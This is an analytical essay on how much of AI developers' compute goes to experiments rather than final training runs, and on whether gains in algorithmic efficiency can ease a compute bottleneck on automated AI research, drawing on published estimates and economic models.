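# How algorithmic efficiency gains ease the compute limit on AI experiments

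## What AI experiments are and what they cost

Companies that build large AI models improve them by using more computing power, usually called compute, and by finding better ways to use it, through new model designs, training procedures and data. Researchers find these better methods mostly by trial. They make a change, train a model with it, compare that model with one trained without it, and keep the change if it helps. These trials need the same scarce chips that train the released models and serve customers, so developers ration the chips. *Experiment compute* is the part of a developer's compute used to test ideas.

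Compute rationing matters more now that AI systems do some of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe signs of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and they ask whether it could keep accelerating without more human labor or more chips. A developer can copy an automated researcher as often as it likes, but the copies still need chips to run experiments. But better methods also reduce the compute needed for the next experiment, so research might ease its own compute limit.

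### What developers run before a frontier run

The *frontier run* is the training run that produces a developer's most capable model. It is too expensive to repeat, so developers try to use cheaper runs to make as many decisions as possible.

Most of these experiments are small training runs. Researchers train a model much smaller than the planned one on a fraction of the text and record its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Many small runs are hyperparameter searches, which repeat the same run with different settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the model). Others compare data mixtures, for example by using more code and less web text. In an ablation, researchers remove or change only one component of a working recipe, so that any difference in the result comes from that component.

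Results from small models are useful only if they hold for large ones, so researchers run scaling studies. They train one recipe at several sizes, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate it to the size they intend to build. Before a very large run, developers also do "derisking runs", rehearsals meant to expose problems while they are still cheap to fix.

Researchers also experiment on the stages that follow pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Each complete attempt is called a *rollout*. A reinforcement learning experiment might test a new scoring rule or a new set of tasks, and most of its compute goes into producing rollouts. Evaluations involve no training. Researchers run the model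 on a set of test problems to see whether a change helped.

It is sometimes unclear whether a training run is an experiment or part of final training. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The developers ran one late stage of the larger model's training twice, at two learning rates, and merged the results into one model. Each run took about 9,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour. The two runs resemble a hyperparameter search, but both count as final training because the merged model uses both results.

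### How much of the compute goes to experiments

Olmo 3 is also the best-measured case of how much compute AI experiments use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the GPU-hours of the whole project, whereas most developers report only the final run or nothing. The project used 8.34 million GPU-hours. Final runs took 1.49 million, and the other 82.2% went to development, meaning hyperparameter searches, data-mixture experiments, ablations and failed runs.

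| Stage of Olmo 3 | Final runs (thousand GPU-hours) | Development (thousand GPU-hours) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,285 | 2,790 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training (a shorter stage on curated data) and data mixing | 62 | 2,419 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (imitating sample answers) | 21 | 278 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 2 | 65 | 97.1% |
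| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 36 | 467 | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: producing rollouts | 80 | 830 | 91.3% |
| All stages | 1,485 | 6,850 | 82.2% |

Pretraining has the lowest development share because its final runs are so large. In mid-training, the team spent about 39 hours on development for every hour of the final run. Pretraining and mid-training together make up 76% of all development hours and reinforcement learning about 19%, so at least in this project, most experiment compute went to ordinary training runs. Morrison and colleagues give no separate figure for evaluations, and they exclude from these totals about 4.9 million hours spent generating synthetic training data on a different kind of chip.

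An earlier accounting by Morrison and others put development at only about half of total compute. They argue that the difference comes from the number of stages. A project that only pretrains has one major cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

Olmo 3 is small by the standards of the leading companies, which don't publish their GPU-hours, so outsiders have to work from spending figures instead. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends, did this for OpenAI in Josh You's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025). According to press reports, documents that OpenAI had shown investors listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, after spreading the research expense over "multiple years". Josh You assumed two years, which makes the research bill for 2024 $2 billion and the R&D total $5 billion.

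To estimate the share spent on final training runs, You priced the final run of each model that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. That window starts a quarter later than the spending period because models come out some time after they are trained. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, You assumed a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, You estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted it to dollars. The final runs together came to roughly $500 million, about 10% of spending on R&D compute.

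This estimate involves a lot of guesswork, and the figures for the last quarter are projections because the investor documents date from September 2024. But the conclusion holds under quite different assumptions. The final runs' share would be about 12% if the research expense covered one year instead of two, and about 8% if it covered three. If every high-end guess about GPT-4.5 were right, its run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still under a quarter of the total.

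One company in one year could be a fluke. In early 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute: $141 million and $216 million over the twelve-month periods that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used. They matched each period to the models that came out one quarter later and priced the final runs with this formula:

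cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second of the chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. On the chips Denain and Wu assumed, a run of 10²⁴ operations at 25% utilization and $2 an hour takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs a little over $2 million. Since nobody outside the companies knows the utilization or the price, they drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times and reported the spread of the results.

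Their central estimates are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because they could not subtract the experiments behind Hailuo from the total.

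The three estimates from financial data and the one direct count all put final runs at between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute. In the financial estimates, the remainder includes synthetic data and models that were never released, as well as experiments. These estimates also measure shares of spending rather than computation. Denain and Wu point out that chips tend to do less useful work per hour in research, where jobs fail and machines wait between runs. If OpenAI's research ran at half the utilization of its final runs (a hypothetical figure), the final runs would make up 10% of spending but about 18% of the operations performed.

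These estimates are also getting old, and spending has grown since. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's R&D compute bill was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also judged that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone. None of these newer figures separates experiments from frontier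 runs. If the older proportions still held, Anthropic's experiments and other development work would have cost more than $3 billion in the first half of 2026.

AI agents that write research code also run on chips, and this newer expense may be changing how developers divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much developers spend on these agents, but they quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share was probably tiny at the start, but chips used to run agents aren't available for experiments.

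### Why experiments could become the limit

The bottleneck objection to fast automated progress is that more researchers can't speed things up much without more compute for experiments. Suppose a developer has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for 10,000 experiments a year. It then adds the equivalent of 99,000 automated researchers but no chips for experiments. Ideas, code and analysis become abundant, but the number of experiments stays the same, so the average falls from ten a year for each researcher to one for every ten researchers. If nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without trying it, progress will go about as fast as testing does, and adding researchers will help little. In economists' terms, research labor and experiment compute would be complements, like drivers and trucks. The objection applies even if the automated researchers are excellent, because they could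 still spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How far this is true depends on how well researchers' thinking can replace running experiments. Better researchers could pick better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early, or learn more from each result. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this trade-off from how companies responded to changes in the relative price of labor and compute, but according to Cunningham and colleagues the findings were inconclusive. The cleanest test would be for a company to randomly assign labor and compute to its teams and compare what they produce, but that would be expensive. A cheap substitute is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

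Moving chips around inside the company would not help much either. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024 and spent the money on the rest of its R&D, that budget would have grown by about 11%. For the Olmo 3 team, the gain would have been 22%. If Anthropic had moved every chip that served customers in the first half of 2026 to R&D, its R&D budget would have grown by less than two-thirds, and it could not have served any customers. A company could get each of these gains only once. If the stock of chips is fixed and experiments already use most of it, the remaining way to run more experiments is to make each one use less compute.

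### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

*Algorithmic efficiency*, written A, is the usual measure of how much the compute needed for training has fallen. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose the standard recipe needs 1,000 GPU-hours to reach a certain test score and has an A of 1. A new recipe that needs 500 GPU-hours to reach the same score has an A of 2. The developer can train an equally good model with half the compute, or use the full 1,000 GPU-hours on the new recipe and get a model as good as the old recipe would have produced with 2,000. Those 2,000 GPU-hours are the run's *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by A.

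The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better data also counts. Epoch AI's newsletter essay on the subject uses "software progress" for that reason.

A has grown fast by every published estimate. The compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The Epoch essay's best guess for all of training, including the later stages, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimates mostly come from comparing models released by different companies, often without knowing how much compute went into them.

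Using a single number for A also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a huge one. On a plot of capability against training compute, the old and new recipes would then be parallel lines, with the new one shifted to the left. If the lines aren't parallel, efficiency at the scale of experiments (a_e) differs from efficiency at the scale of the frontier run (a_f), and a developer can make a large gain in a_f without reducing the compute its small tests need.

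If a_e doubles, the developer with a fixed stock of chips can run 20,000 experiments of the same quality instead of 10,000. Or it can run 10,000 experiments with twice the effective compute each, which it will want if a useful test has to grow along with the frontier model. Whether useful tests do have to grow this way is unsettled, and a better training recipe does not by itself make a rollout any shorter. Efficiency gains may remove the limit that fixed chips put on research, or the compute needed for a useful test may rise as fast as the gains reduce it.

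## Whether cheaper training means more experiments

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, thinks the bottleneck objection is wrong to treat compute as the scarce input. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, he argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could therefore keep running more experiments as long as its algorithms kept improving.

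### How fixed compute would cap progress

Davidson was replying to a specific calculation. Economists often model output with a formula that allows two inputs to replace each other more or less easily. Applied to AI research, it reads:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is research compute, and L is research labor, human or automated. The weight α sets how much each input matters, and Davidson puts it at 0.5. The exponent ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements, and adding labor to a fixed K raises Y only toward a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) × K, because the labor term shrinks toward zero as L grows.

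If K and L both equal 1 today, the current pace of research is also 1, and the ceiling is the largest speedup possible on today's chips. Researchers at Epoch AI had borrowed a value from a study of US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. The ceiling is then about 5.7, so even an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would speed up progress less than sixfold. Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from across the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100.

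He has several objections to applying these numbers to AI research. The economic studies often compare cases where the ratio of labor to capital differs by about a factor of two, while automation could change that ratio in AI research by several orders of magnitude. Factories also have no obvious equivalent of testing an idea on a smaller model.

The point about experiments holds even if the formula and the borrowed numbers are right. If K is the number of experiments rather than the number of chips, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles K and therefore the ceiling, which is proportional to K. With ρ at −0.4, the ceiling rises from 5.7 to about 11 after one doubling and to about 45 after three.

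A sceptic can answer that ideas get harder to find because researchers make the easy discoveries first. A developer would then need to run more experiments each year to keep progressing at the same rate, so it matters whether efficiency gains increase the number of experiments worth running.

### When the tests have to grow too

Davidson also states the main objection to his own argument. A developer that finds a better training recipe will normally use it in the frontier run too, which makes the frontier model more capable for the same compute. Perhaps the only informative tests are *near-frontier experiments*, whose compute is a fixed fraction of the frontier run's. If so, the gain that lets a test reach a given capability with less compute also raises the capability that an informative test must reach.

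Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 90 for research and 10 for the final training run. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the final run takes 0.1 units, so the developer can run 900 of them. If algorithmic efficiency then doubles, training a model as capable as the old test models takes only 0.05 units, and the developer can run 1,800 such experiments. But the final run still uses 10 units, and now produces a model that would previously have taken 20. An experiment that uses 1% as much compute as the new run still takes 0.1 units, so the developer can still run only 900 of those.

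Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention in passing one reason tests might have to keep pace with model size: an algorithm that works well for a model the size of GPT-2 might work badly for one the size of GPT-4. If so, a researcher who has tested a method only on small models doesn't know whether to use it in a large one.

The developer could avoid this problem for a while by keeping the frontier model as capable as it is and using the whole gain to reduce training compute. The final run would then use 5 units instead of 10, leaving 95 for research. An experiment at 1% of that run would use 0.05 units, so the developer could run 1,900 experiments. But it would have no better model to show for its discovery, and when it did decide to build a bigger one, it would still have to find out whether its new methods worked at that size.

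### A formula for the number of useful experiments

Neither Davidson nor Whitfill and Wu write the relation in the following way, but it summarizes the disagreement in one line:

N = K · a_e / S

N is the number of useful experiments a developer can run, K is its experiment compute, a_e is algorithmic efficiency at the scale of experiments, and S is the effective compute each useful experiment needs. In the example, K is 90, a_e starts at 1 and S starts at 0.1, so N starts at 900.

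Now hold the hardware fixed and assume that every gain helps small and large runs equally, so that a single number A describes both (real gains can be lopsided). The frontier run's effective compute then grows in proportion to A. If the effective compute of a useful experiment has to grow as A^κ, the number of experiments grows as

N ∝ A^(1 − κ)

The exponent κ, the *required-size exponent*, is 0 if useful tests never have to grow and 1 if they have to grow in proportion to the frontier run. These are the numbers for the developer that starts with 900 experiments:

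| κ | Experiments after efficiency doubles | Experiments after efficiency rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
| 0.25 | 1,510 | 5,060 |
| 0.5 | 1,270 | 2,850 |
| 0.75 | 1,070 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 |

Davidson's doubling is the top row, and the near-frontier objection is the bottom one. The rows between them support Davidson less than they may seem to. If κ is 0.75, tests grow more slowly than the frontier run, but a tenfold gain in efficiency still less than doubles the number of experiments. The formula also allows κ to exceed 1. If larger models kept developing problems that only tests larger relative to the frontier run could reveal, better algorithms would leave a developer with fewer useful experiments than before.

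### What Whitfill and Wu estimated

Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale tried to settle the matter with data from AI companies. They fitted two models of research. In the first, progress depends on labor and raw research compute. In the second, they replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they define as

N = x · K_res / K_train

K_res is research compute, K_train is training compute, and the multiplier x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a company has equal research and training compute and only full-size tests are informative, x is 1 and the company can run one experiment. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand experiments.

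Algorithmic efficiency does not appear in this formula because, as Whitfill and Wu explain in a footnote, a better algorithm raises the effective compute of research and of training in the same proportion. In the terms used above, each useful experiment needs A · K_train / x of effective compute and research has A · K_res available, so A cancels when the second is divided by the first. This is the case where κ is 1.

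With K_res and K_train both fixed, N can grow only if x grows. A company with an x of 1,000 runs ten times as many experiments as one with an x of 100, but neither company's count grows if its x stays the same. For x to grow, researchers must learn to extrapolate from smaller experiments, so that a test that used to need 1% of the frontier run's compute needs 0.5%, then 0.25%. If x grew as A^(1 − κ), the two formulas would give identical results, so asking whether κ is below 1 is the same as asking whether extrapolation improves as algorithms do.

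Whitfill and Wu did not try to measure x. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. With a σ of 1, the company ends up using twice as much compute per employee, and with a σ of 0 it changes nothing. An elasticity above 1 means that the inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input can cap progress. (The manufacturing figure behind the ceiling of 5.7 is an elasticity of about 0.7.)

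Their data consist of 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and compute prices from chip rental rates. DeepMind's financial statements, and OpenAI's from its years as a nonprofit, give total spending on staff. Whitfill and Wu relied on job postings, salary websites and news reports for the other wages.

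The two models produced opposite results, with σ estimated at 2.58 for raw compute and −0.10 for near-frontier experiments. A σ of 2.58 means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises about sixfold, so research could make up for a shortage of chips with more labor. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also rises.

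The results split because arithmetic operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment sized to match them became more expensive relative to wages. Companies bought far more operations per employee as the price fell, which looks like substituting compute for labor. But measured by the price of a frontier-sized experiment, they kept paying for compute as it became more expensive, which looks like they could not do without it.

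Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only wage differences that local pay predicts | 2.77 | 0.13 |

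The paper overstates how similar the results are when it describes them as qualitatively similar throughout. The elasticity in the raw-compute column is 0.89, which, unlike the others, is below 1 and implies that compute and labor are complements, although with a standard error of 0.10 it could easily be 1. So the finding that labor can replace raw compute depends on how one prices the compute.

How compute is priced also matters for Davidson's argument. If better algorithms make each operation more useful, then the price of experiments has fallen faster than the price of operations. Suppose wages double relative to the price of an operation, and a company responds by using six times as many operations per employee. The elasticity of substitution is ln 6 / ln 2, or 2.58. But if algorithmic efficiency also quadrupled, effective compute per employee rose 24-fold while wages rose eightfold relative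 to the price of effective compute. The elasticity is then ln 24 / ln 8, or 1.53. The more that efficiency gains apply to experiments, the weaker this evidence that labor can substitute for experiments. Davidson needs such evidence less than others do, though, because on his view the number of experiments grows with the number of researchers.

### The missing data on research compute

A more serious problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed that each company's research compute was a third of its estimated training compute in every year, based on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables.

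The ratio comes from the same reported figures that Josh You used to estimate how OpenAI divided its spending. Epoch AI combined the two categories because outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes them. You estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on the rest of its R&D as on final training runs, so most of what the company recorded as training was probably something else, including experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of one third, which is 27 times smaller.

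An error of that size would not affect the estimate of σ if it were the same every year, because multiplying all the research compute figures by 27 changes only the constant in the regression. The problem is the assumption that the ratio never changed. If K_res is always a third of K_train, the number of near-frontier experiments is always x/3, so there is no variation from which to estimate how companies adjust it. Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

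The algebra is worse than the footnote suggests. The quantity that the regression tries to explain is research compute per employee, which under their assumption is

ln(K_res / headcount) = ln K_train − ln 3 − ln(headcount)

The near-frontier version of the regression also includes ln K_train as an explanatory variable. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the equation, and the explanatory variable accounts for it perfectly, which leaves only headcount to explain. The σ of −0.10 means that when a company's wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, its headcount was about 0.1% higher than its training compute alone would predict. This estimate contains no information about experiments, and it may only show that AI companies raised pay and hired quickly in the same years.

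The same algebra weakens Whitfill and Wu's argument for taking the second model seriously. They point out that if the raw-compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, yet it changes the estimate a great deal. But training compute was already part of the quantity they were trying to explain, so adding it would have changed the estimate in almost any case. The raw-compute figure of 2.58 measures how much training compute per employee grew as chips became cheaper, but companies had other reasons to train bigger models in those years, such as competition and a surge in investment.

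Some evidence also suggests that the ratio is not constant. The shares that Denain and Wu calculated imply that other R&D compute cost 9.4 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI but only 3.4 times as much at MiniMax. The regressions can account for lasting differences between companies but not for changes within a company, which may be large. The ratio of development to final runs rose from about 1 to 4.6 between Morrison and colleagues' two accountings of open models.

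In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, write that, apart from the quality of the data, it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute, so they don't know κ. In the 2025 estimates, the same 27 observations led to opposite conclusions under the two assumptions about κ, but the estimates don't establish which assumption is true.

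### Whether small experiments are enough

Davidson has two replies to the near-frontier objection. One is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, because they might be able to extrapolate from tests that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the developer's compute. He gives no measurements to support this possibility.

The closest thing to a measurement is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The paper lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the arithmetic operations in all the training runs described in the original research paper.

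Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Roughly half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, and nine needed a negligible number of operations. Several only perform the same calculation faster, so researchers know without training a model that the result will be the same. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, which spreads a model's training over many chips, took almost no computation but required a large cluster.

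A low total in 2017 is weak evidence about κ, however, because frontier models were small then too, so the trend is more useful. Barnett found that the compute behind a new innovation grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At these rates, the compute used for an innovation's experiments shrinks by nearly half each year as a share of the compute used for a frontier training run.

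One can turn these growth rates into a rough value for κ. Since κ refers to effective compute, both rates have to include the growth of algorithmic efficiency, which Barnett puts at about threefold a year. The effective compute of experiments then grew about 7.6-fold a year, and that of frontier runs, taking 4.5 as the middle of the range, about 13.5-fold. The exponent is

κ ≈ ln 7.6 / ln 13.5 ≈ 0.78

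Barnett's confidence interval alone puts this between 0.66 and 0.89. On fixed hardware, a tenfold gain in efficiency would then multiply the number of useful experiments by about 1.7, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 across that interval.

This figure could be too high, because it reflects the compute researchers used, and they may have run larger tests simply because they had more chips. Barnett expects researchers short of compute would work at smaller scales and give up sooner on unpromising experiments. His totals also cover everything in a paper, so if later papers contain more experiments, the totals grew faster than the size of a typical test.

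Barnett's estimate could also be too low, because it counts only successful ideas and only the work in the paper that introduced each one. Checking that an idea still works in a large model often takes much more compute than finding it, and those checks may be published in later papers or not at all. The count mostly leaves out the tests that a company runs just before it commits to a frontier training run, which are the tests most likely to grow in step with the run. It also leaves out most of the innovations that leading companies kept to themselves and most of the work done after pretraining.

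Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. Davidson is a coauthor, along with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs and might find better ways to do so. But small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at ever larger frontier scales. Davidson's reply requires κ to be clearly below 1, and Barnett's data make that likely for published ideas about pretraining. The data don't suggest that κ is anywhere near 0, as it would have to be for each doubling of efficiency to double the number of useful experiments.

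### Whether near-frontier experiments became scarcer

Davidson also replies that the past ten years contradict the objection. Over that period, he writes, frontier runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run considerably fewer near-frontier experiments. If progress depended on those experiments, it should have slowed down, but in his view it did not.

The first part is right for the world as a whole. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips. At those rates, the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run falls by 18% to 34% a year. Chip sales have probably not closed the gap since. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

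But researchers run experiments on their employer's chips, and the leading companies have been taking a growing share of the world's supply. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compute spending has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A dollar also buys more computation over time. If that gain is about 1.3-fold a year, a figure Barnett uses, the two companies' compute has been growing about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year, which is close to the long-run growth in compute for frontier runs.

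This comparison is crude because the spending figures include compute for serving customers and cover only a few years, and because frontier runs have not grown steadily lately. GPT-5's final run, for example, was smaller than GPT-4.5's. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of near-frontier experiments inside the companies that matter most may have stayed about level while the world's total fell. If so, the past decade was a much milder test of the objection than Davidson describes.

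Even if the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant, the strictest form of the objection, which sets σ to zero, would not explain steady progress. If ideas get harder to find, a constant number of experiments should produce slower and slower progress. A σ of zero means that near-frontier experiments and labor are perfect complements, so rapid growth in staff could not have offset the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year. Steady progress with a constant number of experiments would suggest that the extra people found ways to learn more from each experiment, or to learn from smaller ones.

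It is hard to be sure that progress was steady, because Epoch AI's 80% range for the yearly gain in efficiency runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which is too wide to rule out a substantial slowdown. Software and compute also improved together throughout this period, and Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of software progress may include gains that came from growing compute or that only growing compute made possible. Those gains would have kept the measured rate up even if researchers were running short of useful experiments, but they would stop if hardware were fixed.

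So the history is evidence against the claim that progress is strictly proportional to the number of near-frontier experiments, though those experiments may still be important. But it is weak evidence about a period in which automated researchers outnumber human ones a thousand to one, because the ratio of researchers to experiments has never been close to what it would be then.

### What data could settle the question

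Chan and colleagues write that the limited data available point to a hard limit if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. They think software improvements alone could not then compress years of progress into months. They are referring to Whitfill and Wu's data, analyzed on the assumption that the ratio of experiment compute to frontier compute is constant. They also repeat that efficiency gains cancel out under this assumption, which follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the estimates.

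Whitfill himself does not treat the limit as established. In a July 2026 research note for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, he and Tom Cunningham consider several factors that could cause an acceleration to fade, including a shortage of experiments. They do not find the evidence for any of these factors overwhelming (METR, 2026).

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide R&D spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. A few years of such reports would replace the assumed one-third with actual figures, and someone could then run Whitfill and Wu's regression properly. But spending totals would not reveal κ. A company that doubled its experiment budget might be running twice as many tests or the same number at twice the size. To separate the two, the company would have to record,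 for each change it adopted in a frontier model, the size of the largest experiment it needed before it trusted that change. Developers presumably have this information in their logs.

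## Gains that appear only at large scale

In the calculations so far, every gain helps small and large runs equally. But some of the biggest improvements in language models saved far more compute in large runs than in small ones, so efficiency at the frontier (a_f) grew faster than efficiency in experiments (a_e). If tests have to keep up with the frontier model to be useful, these gains tighten the compute limit, because they help the frontier model more than the tests.

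### Shifting the curve and steepening it

When researchers train one recipe at many sizes, the loss usually falls along a power law:

L = L₀ + a · C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is training compute, and L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Plotting L − L₀ against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line that slopes down. The constant a sets the line's height, and the exponent α sets its slope.

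A new recipe that lowers a and leaves α alone shifts the whole line, so it saves the same proportion of compute at 10¹⁵ operations as at 10²³. A recipe that raises α makes the line steeper, and its advantage grows with the size of the run. This is a *scale-dependent gain*. Setting the two recipes' losses equal gives the ratio of the compute they need:

gain ∝ C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

Here C is the compute used with the new recipe. A researcher can measure a gain once, in a small run, if they know it is the same at every scale. If the gain depends on scale, they have to do runs of several sizes and extrapolate.

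Most estimates of algorithmic progress can't distinguish gains that are the same at every scale from gains that grow with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) models capability as a linear function of the logarithm of compute. It assumes that progress raises this line without changing its slope, but acknowledges that the slope might change instead. Testing this would require comparing the gains at fixed training budgets of very different sizes, which the paper leaves to future work.

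### What Gundlach and colleagues measured

The main evidence comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions had made language-model training more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that an earlier study had estimated at 22,000 times.

The first ablations used a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each replaced one component with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The modern optimizer, which uses the model's errors to update it, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, saved about as much. A newer way of encoding word positions gave a factor of 1.44 and a newer activation function 1.17, while learning-rate schedules made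 less than 5% difference.

These gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four of the components gives a predicted combined gain of a factor of 3.43, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the difference was only a factor of 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't fit it.

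Since the ablations explained so little, the team compared whole architectures at different scales. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters on web text, and did the same with similarly sized LSTMs, the standard networks for language before the Transformer. The runs used roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ operations, though the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵ operations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ it needed 26 times as much.

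The fitted slopes were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grows as about C^0.39, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute (C). A Transformer with the 2017 components had a slope of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one, so the later components shifted the line but hardly steepened it.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the lines to 2 × 10²³ operations, their figure for the compute frontier in 2025, although the largest runs that year used far more. A hand calculation roughly reproduces their result. Compute rises by a factor of 2 × 10⁸ from the 10¹⁵ starting point, which multiplies the initial 6.3 by about 1,660 and gives 10,400. They also include a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. This brings the total to about 21,000, compared with their 21,400.

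| Change | Gain at 2 × 10²³ operations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 846× | 68% |
| Better ratio of data to parameters | nearly 10× | 23% |
| Everything else | about 2.5× | 9% |

The shares refer to logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two changes make up 91% of the total, and both depend on scale.

### The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction

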